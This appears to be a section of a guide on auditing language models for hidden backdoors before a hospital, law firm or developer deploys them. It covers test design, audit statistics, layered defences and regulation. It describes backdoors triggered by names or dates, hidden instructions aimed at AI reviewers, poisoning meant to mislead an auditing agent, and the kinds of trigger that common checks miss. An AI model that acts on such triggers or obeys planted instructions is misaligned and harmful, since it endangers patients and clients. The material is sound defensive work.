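Names are the easiest features to test. The auditor can keep the facts of a dispute and change only the law firm on the letterhead or the judge assigned to the case. Swapping the names of the claimant and the defendant is also a good test, because the stronger legal position should stay with the role. A model may have good reason to adapt the style of an argument to a particular judge, but the judge's name should not affect which precedents it treats as binding or the appeal deadline it gives.

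Jurisdiction needs more care because the law often differs from one jurisdiction to another. A model that gives different deadlines for Scotland and England, for example, may be correct in both cases. Specialists should work out the correct answer for each court in advance, and the auditor should count an answer as harmful only if it is wrong for the court in question.

The auditor should write the test documents or check them for hidden instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* mentions 18 research manuscripts that contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to review them positively. If a real document from an opposing party contained a similar instruction, a model without a backdoor might follow it and change its answer.

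A program can easily recognise invented authorities by looking up each citation, but they are a poor outcome for a paired test if the model often invents them without a trigger. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites hallucination rates of 58 per cent for ChatGPT 4 and 88 per cent for Llama 2 on specific questions about federal court cases. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. Suppose a model invented an authority in 58 per cent of its answers, independently each time. Even if the feature had no effect, the first answer would be sound and the second harmful in 0.42 × 0.58, or about 24 per cent, of pairs. With 200 features, the threshold would rise from 7 to 24 harmful changes in 50 pairs. A trigger that caused an invention every time could change only the 42 per cent of answers that were already sound, or 21 in 50 on average, so the test would miss it about three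 times in four.

Deadlines are a better place to start, because lawyers can choose questions to which the court's rules give a single date, and a program can check the answers. The auditor can then do a preliminary run and remove the questions that the model often gets wrong. For precedents, the auditor can use well-known disputes in which specialists agree on one or two controlling cases. If the model reliably cites those cases in the plain version of a question but omits them when a certain firm's name appears, 50 pairs of questions should be enough to show it.

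## Deciding whether to accept the model

Test results will rarely prove whether the model has a backdoor, so the decision whether to use it also depends on how common backdoors are among such models and how much damage a mistake would do.

### How much a flag or a pass means

The auditing agent of Egler and colleagues caught 56.2 per cent of poisoned models at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Let π be the share of poisoned models among those a buyer might receive, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Bayes' rule then gives

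P(poisoned | flag) = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

P(poisoned | pass) = π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 models.

| | One in 1,000 poisoned | One in 20 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged | 56 | 2,810 |
| Clean models flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | 5.3% | 75% |
| Poisoned models passed | 44 | 2,190 |
| Clean models passed | 98,901 | 94,050 |
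| Chance that a passed model is poisoned | 0.04% | 2.3% |

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, about 95 in every 100 flags are false alarms, and a pass only lowers the risk from 0.10 to about 0.04 per cent. If one in 20 is poisoned, three flags in four are correct, but a model that passes still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being poisoned. That is more than 20 times the risk of an unaudited model in the first case. The real prevalence is unknown, so a buyer should check whether the decision changes between a low and a high guess.

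The value of a flag also depends heavily on the false positive rate, which Egler and colleagues could measure only roughly. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent, even if the audits were independent. If the rate is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned falls from 5.3 to 1.1 per cent in the first case and from 75 to 37 per cent in the second. The chance that a model that passes is poisoned hardly changes.

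The detection rate may not apply to a narrow backdoor either. The 56.2 per cent figure counts only risk scores of 9 or 10, which the agent's instructions reserve for severe failures across several domains. For a model with potential for misuse "in limited scenarios", the instructions suggest a 5 or 6. The agent could find that one brand name makes the model double a drug dose, describe the problem correctly and still give the model a 6. A buyer of a medical model should rewrite the scale so that a single confirmed dangerous change earns the top score, and then remeasure the detection rate.

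### The cost of each mistake

Let C be the cost of refusing a clean model and L the loss from using a backdoored one. If p is the chance that the model has a backdoor, refusing it is cheaper on average when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a hospital would lose $200,000 by refusing a clean model and $20 million by using a backdoored one. The threshold is then about 1 per cent. The hospital should accept a model that passes the audit if the prevalence is one in 1,000, but refuse it if the prevalence is one in 20. A hospital may not want to put a price on injured patients, but it will have to compare the two mistakes somehow.

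Limits on use can change the decision because they reduce the loss, L. If a pharmacist checks every dose and this cuts the loss to $2 million, the threshold rises to 9 per cent, so the hospital can accept a risk of 2.3 per cent. Other buyers, such as a law firm that can download a similar model in an afternoon, lose very little by refusing, so they should refuse on much weaker evidence.

A flag is usually a reason to investigate before deciding. The agent reports its evidence along with its score, and the auditor can check that evidence with paired tests. For example, if the agent suspects a phrase, the auditor can run 50 prompts with and without it. If adding the phrase makes the answer harmful in 35 of the 50 pairs, the base rate of backdoored models hardly matters any more.

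### Two checks with the same weakness

Suppose the buyer runs a second check with the same detection and false positive rates. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 0.438², or about 19 per cent, of poisoned models. Passing both would then lower the risk that the model is poisoned from 5 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

But some backdoors may be hard for both checks to find. Imagine 100 poisoned models, 40 of which have a trigger that neither check can activate. Each check catches about 56 of the other 60. The first check misses 44 models, and the second catches nearly all of the four easier ones but none of the 40. Together they miss 40 models instead of 19, and two passes lower the risk only to 2.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent after one. The correct calculation is

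P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed),

and in this example the last factor is about 0.92, not 0.44.

Checks are likely to fail together when they rely on the same thing.

| What the checks rely on | Checks | A backdoor they could all miss |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger turning up in ordinary prompts | Benchmarks, direct questions, simulated scenarios | One with a rare fixed phrase |
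| A clean base model | Comparison of weights or outputs | One already in the base model |
| Memorised training text | Generated user turns, self-feeding, Microsoft's scanner | One learned from very few examples |
| Fixed wording in the target behaviour | BAIT, ConfGuard | One that words its answers differently each time |
| Visible traces in the training data | Phrase counts, a language model that reads the data | One learned from number sequences |

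A buyer should therefore choose a second check that relies on something different from the first, though both may still miss the same backdoors. For example, reading the fine-tuning data and comparing the model's weights with the base model's seem very different, but both miss a backdoor that the base model already had.

Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two checks each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent and the buyer investigates whenever either one flags the model, the combined rate can be almost 2 per cent. Giving a single agent more tools can also reduce detection when the buyer tolerates few false alarms. This happened when Egler and colleagues added the dataset summariser to an agent that already had the tailored benchmark.

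### Testing the auditor with control models

An auditor can measure how often the checks fail, and how often they fail on the same model, by trying them on models known to be backdoored or clean. A colleague prepares some models with harmless backdoors and some clean fine-tunes of the same base, then hands them over in random order without labels. The auditor examines them in the usual way, and the colleague counts the detections and false alarms.

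Suppose two checks each catch 12 of 20 backdoored controls. If they failed independently, about three controls would get past both. If seven get past both, the second check adds very little, because it catches only one control that the first missed.

Small sets of controls leave wide margins of error. If an auditor detects 18 of 20 backdoors, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 68 and 99 per cent. If the auditor flags none of 20 clean controls, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. Those models would cost about $36,000 at $120 each, the average cost of a fine-tune for Egler and colleagues. Few buyers will pay that, and those who don't should not claim a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

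The controls should resemble the backdoors the buyer fears. If all 20 respond to a single odd word, a perfect score is very weak evidence that the auditor would notice a trigger based on a patient's age. It's better to include several kinds of trigger and some low poison fractions, and to report results for each kind separately.

An auditor who changes the procedure after seeing the results, or changes the language model that runs the agent, needs new controls to measure the procedure's performance. Using queries and the data viewer, Egler and colleagues' agent detected 20.3 per cent of malicious models at a 1 per cent false positive rate when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and 16.6 per cent when it ran on OpenAI's o3.

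### Procedures for three buyers

#### A hospital with query access

The hospital can't inspect the model, so it should begin with the vendor's records. It should ask for

- the name and origin of the base model;
- the name of whoever did the fine-tuning;
- the sources of the fine-tuning data, including any text that another model wrote;
- an identifier for the exact version on offer.

A medical device vendor may already have much of this. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, issued in January 2025, asks device makers how they obtained any pre-trained model and what dataset its developer used. It also asks them to assess any differences between the version they tested and the one they released.

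If the records are satisfactory, the work can proceed in this order.

1. The vendor keeps the version fixed during the tests and gives the hospital query access to the base model as well, with token probabilities if possible.
2. The auditor tries the procedure on control models. The hospital can't fine-tune the vendor's model, so the vendor or an independent laboratory has to make them. An open model of similar size is a weaker substitute.
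3. Specialists and the auditor run paired tests on the drug names, headings and dates in the hospital's own documents.
4. An auditing agent questions the model and acts out clinical scenarios.
5. The auditor repeats every suspicious result on new cases, with the base model as a control.

The contract should include a hash of the weights, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The hospital can't check the hash because it never receives the file, but an investigator could use it after an incident.

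The hospital can also store the model's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts, then rerun the prompts every week and compare the answers. This would probably reveal that the whole model had been replaced, but could miss a small edit. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's researchers installed a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. Such an edit might not change the model's answers to any of the fixed prompts. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce every change.

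#### A law firm that downloaded open weights

The firm can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one on the developer's own website. A hash beside the download is less useful, because an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A match shows that the firm has the file the developer published, but the model could still contain a backdoor.

The firm should then download the base model from its original developer and compare the weights. If the publisher doesn't name a base, or names one that doesn't fit, the firm can choose another model. If the firm finds nothing suspicious, it can compare the two models' token probabilities and run a trigger search. Paired tests with the names of judges, courts and other law firms come last because they take up lawyers' time, while the earlier checks mostly need computing power.

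The firm should also ask for the training data or a record of its sources. Someone who shares models online may not provide either, and the firm then loses one of the most useful checks. The firm might do better to fine-tune a well-known base model on documents it has chosen itself.

Help Net Security describes a backdoor that a change of date could activate, even though the weights on the firm's computers stay the same. Some of the tests should therefore put future dates in the prompt.

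#### A developer with its own training data

The developer should begin by checking the data, before training if possible. It should record the source and hash of each file so that it can later tell which data produced which model. Reviewers can then read a random sample and count phrases that tend to appear with one kind of answer, while a language model checks the rest for specific behaviours.

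The agent shouldn't be the only one to read the data. Egler and colleagues warn that an attacker could add examples to tell the agent that the dataset is harmless, although their own attempts to distract the agent failed.

The developer can also retrain the model without one of its data sources, such as an outside contractor. If a suspicious behaviour disappears, that contractor's data is the likely cause. Checking five contractors would take five extra fine-tunes, or about $600 at Egler and colleagues' average price. The test can fail if two contractors supplied the same poison, because either source alone might be enough to teach the behaviour.

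After fine-tuning, the developer can give an auditing agent access to the training data and both the base and fine-tuned models, compare the two models' weights, and run paired tests on anything suspicious.

The developer also needs evidence from its own suppliers. The base model's developer should provide the model's origin and hash. Data contractors should disclose who wrote the examples and which model, if any, generated them, because training on a model's output can pass on traits that no one reading the examples would notice.

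#### Refusal, limits on use and repeat audits

| | Hospital | Law firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model if | The vendor won't name the base model or announce changes; a feature causes harmful changes again in new cases | The hash doesn't match; the base is missing or false; the auditor confirms a trigger | Nobody can account for a data source; the auditor confirms a trigger or finds poisoned examples |
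| Limits after acceptance | A clinician approves every dose and referral; a separate program checks doses against the drug guide | A lawyer checks every authority and deadline; the model has no network access and can't file or send documents | A few users receive the model first; the developer monitors single answers |
| Repeat the audit when | The vendor changes the model; the records software changes its headings; a department starts a new use | The firm replaces the file or adds an adapter; a better detection method appears | The developer trains the model again, adds a data source or changes the base |

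A developer that finds poisoned examples can remove them and fine-tune the base model again. Training the affected model further would be riskier, because it doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving a model that can use software tools only the permissions it needs, running the code it writes in isolation, restricting its outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits are worth applying even after a clean audit because they reduce the harm from a backdoor that every test missed.

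A hospital shouldn't assume that a regulator will review every update. The FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* includes guidance from August 2025 on predetermined change control plans, in which a device maker describes updates in advance. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a maker with an authorised plan can bring improvements to market faster if it follows the plan exactly. The hospital should still repeat its own audit, because a planned update may involve new training data.

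### Contents of an audit report

The report should give readers enough information to judge how much a pass means. It needs to state

- the exact model, identified by its version or hash, with the system prompt, settings and dates of the tests;
- the access that the auditor had;
- the triggers and target behaviours tested, with the number of cases for each;
- the detection rate on backdoored control models, with the counts for each kind of trigger;
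- the number of clean controls tested and how many the auditor wrongly flagged;
- every suspicious result, including those that turned out to have an innocent explanation;
- what the auditor did not test.

An auditing agent may leave some of this out. Egler and colleagues' template includes key findings, evidence and a risk score, but not a list of what the agent didn't test.

For the hospital, a useful conclusion might read as follows, with invented figures:

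We had query access to version 4.2 for two weeks in September. We tested 200 features, one at a time, for harmful changes to doses, warnings and referrals, and none reached our threshold. The same procedure found 18 of 20 control backdoors triggered by a drug name or heading, but only 1 of 10 triggered by a topic. We flagged none of 20 clean controls. We did not test images, combinations of features or multi-turn conversations, and we did not see the weights or training data.

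The hospital can tell from this that the pass is fairly good evidence against a backdoor triggered by one of the listed names, but almost no evidence against one triggered by a topic. It couldn't tell the difference if the auditors reported only "We found no backdoor."

The buyer should receive the full list of triggers, but a public version should give only the categories. An attacker who knew the exact list could choose a trigger that wasn't on it.

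### Legal and professional rules

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). This covers both a poisoned dataset and a backdoored base model, but the article doesn't require a backdoor test.

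The article also requires makers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a backdoor can leave that figure unchanged. The Commission must encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, so a standard test may follow. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and reads them as requiring systems to withstand disruptions to their performance.

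Under the EU AI Act, medical software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Annex III of the Act adds systems that triage emergency patients or assess people's eligibility for public healthcare. In legal work, Annex III covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. A private law firm's drafting tool would not normally be covered.

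None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices in the second group. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the rules will apply only after a significant change to its design, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hospital or court buying a model in 2026 therefore has to put its own requirements in the contract.

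#### FDA guidance

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the definition excludes software intended for hospital administration, among other uses. Some of a hospital's models may therefore never go through FDA review.

For AI devices, the most relevant document is the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft recommends that makers of "cyber devices" address data poisoning, among other risks, in their applications. This recommendation doesn't specify a test for backdoors. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year.

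It seems to have had some effect even as a draft. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" since then in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. A hospital can ask to see its vendor's answers.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance on designing, labelling and documenting any device with a cybersecurity risk. Its recommendations are not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026).

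In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker must evaluate the finished device even if another company made the underlying model. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in that model. It also suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that comments are open until 19 October 2026.

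#### Guidance for lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, protect their clients' confidential information, and check the tool's output as closely as the tool and the task require. The opinion is advisory and doesn't call for a backdoor test.

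A lawyer who looks up every citation would catch a backdoor that makes the model invent authorities, but would need to research the law independently to catch one that makes it omit a precedent.
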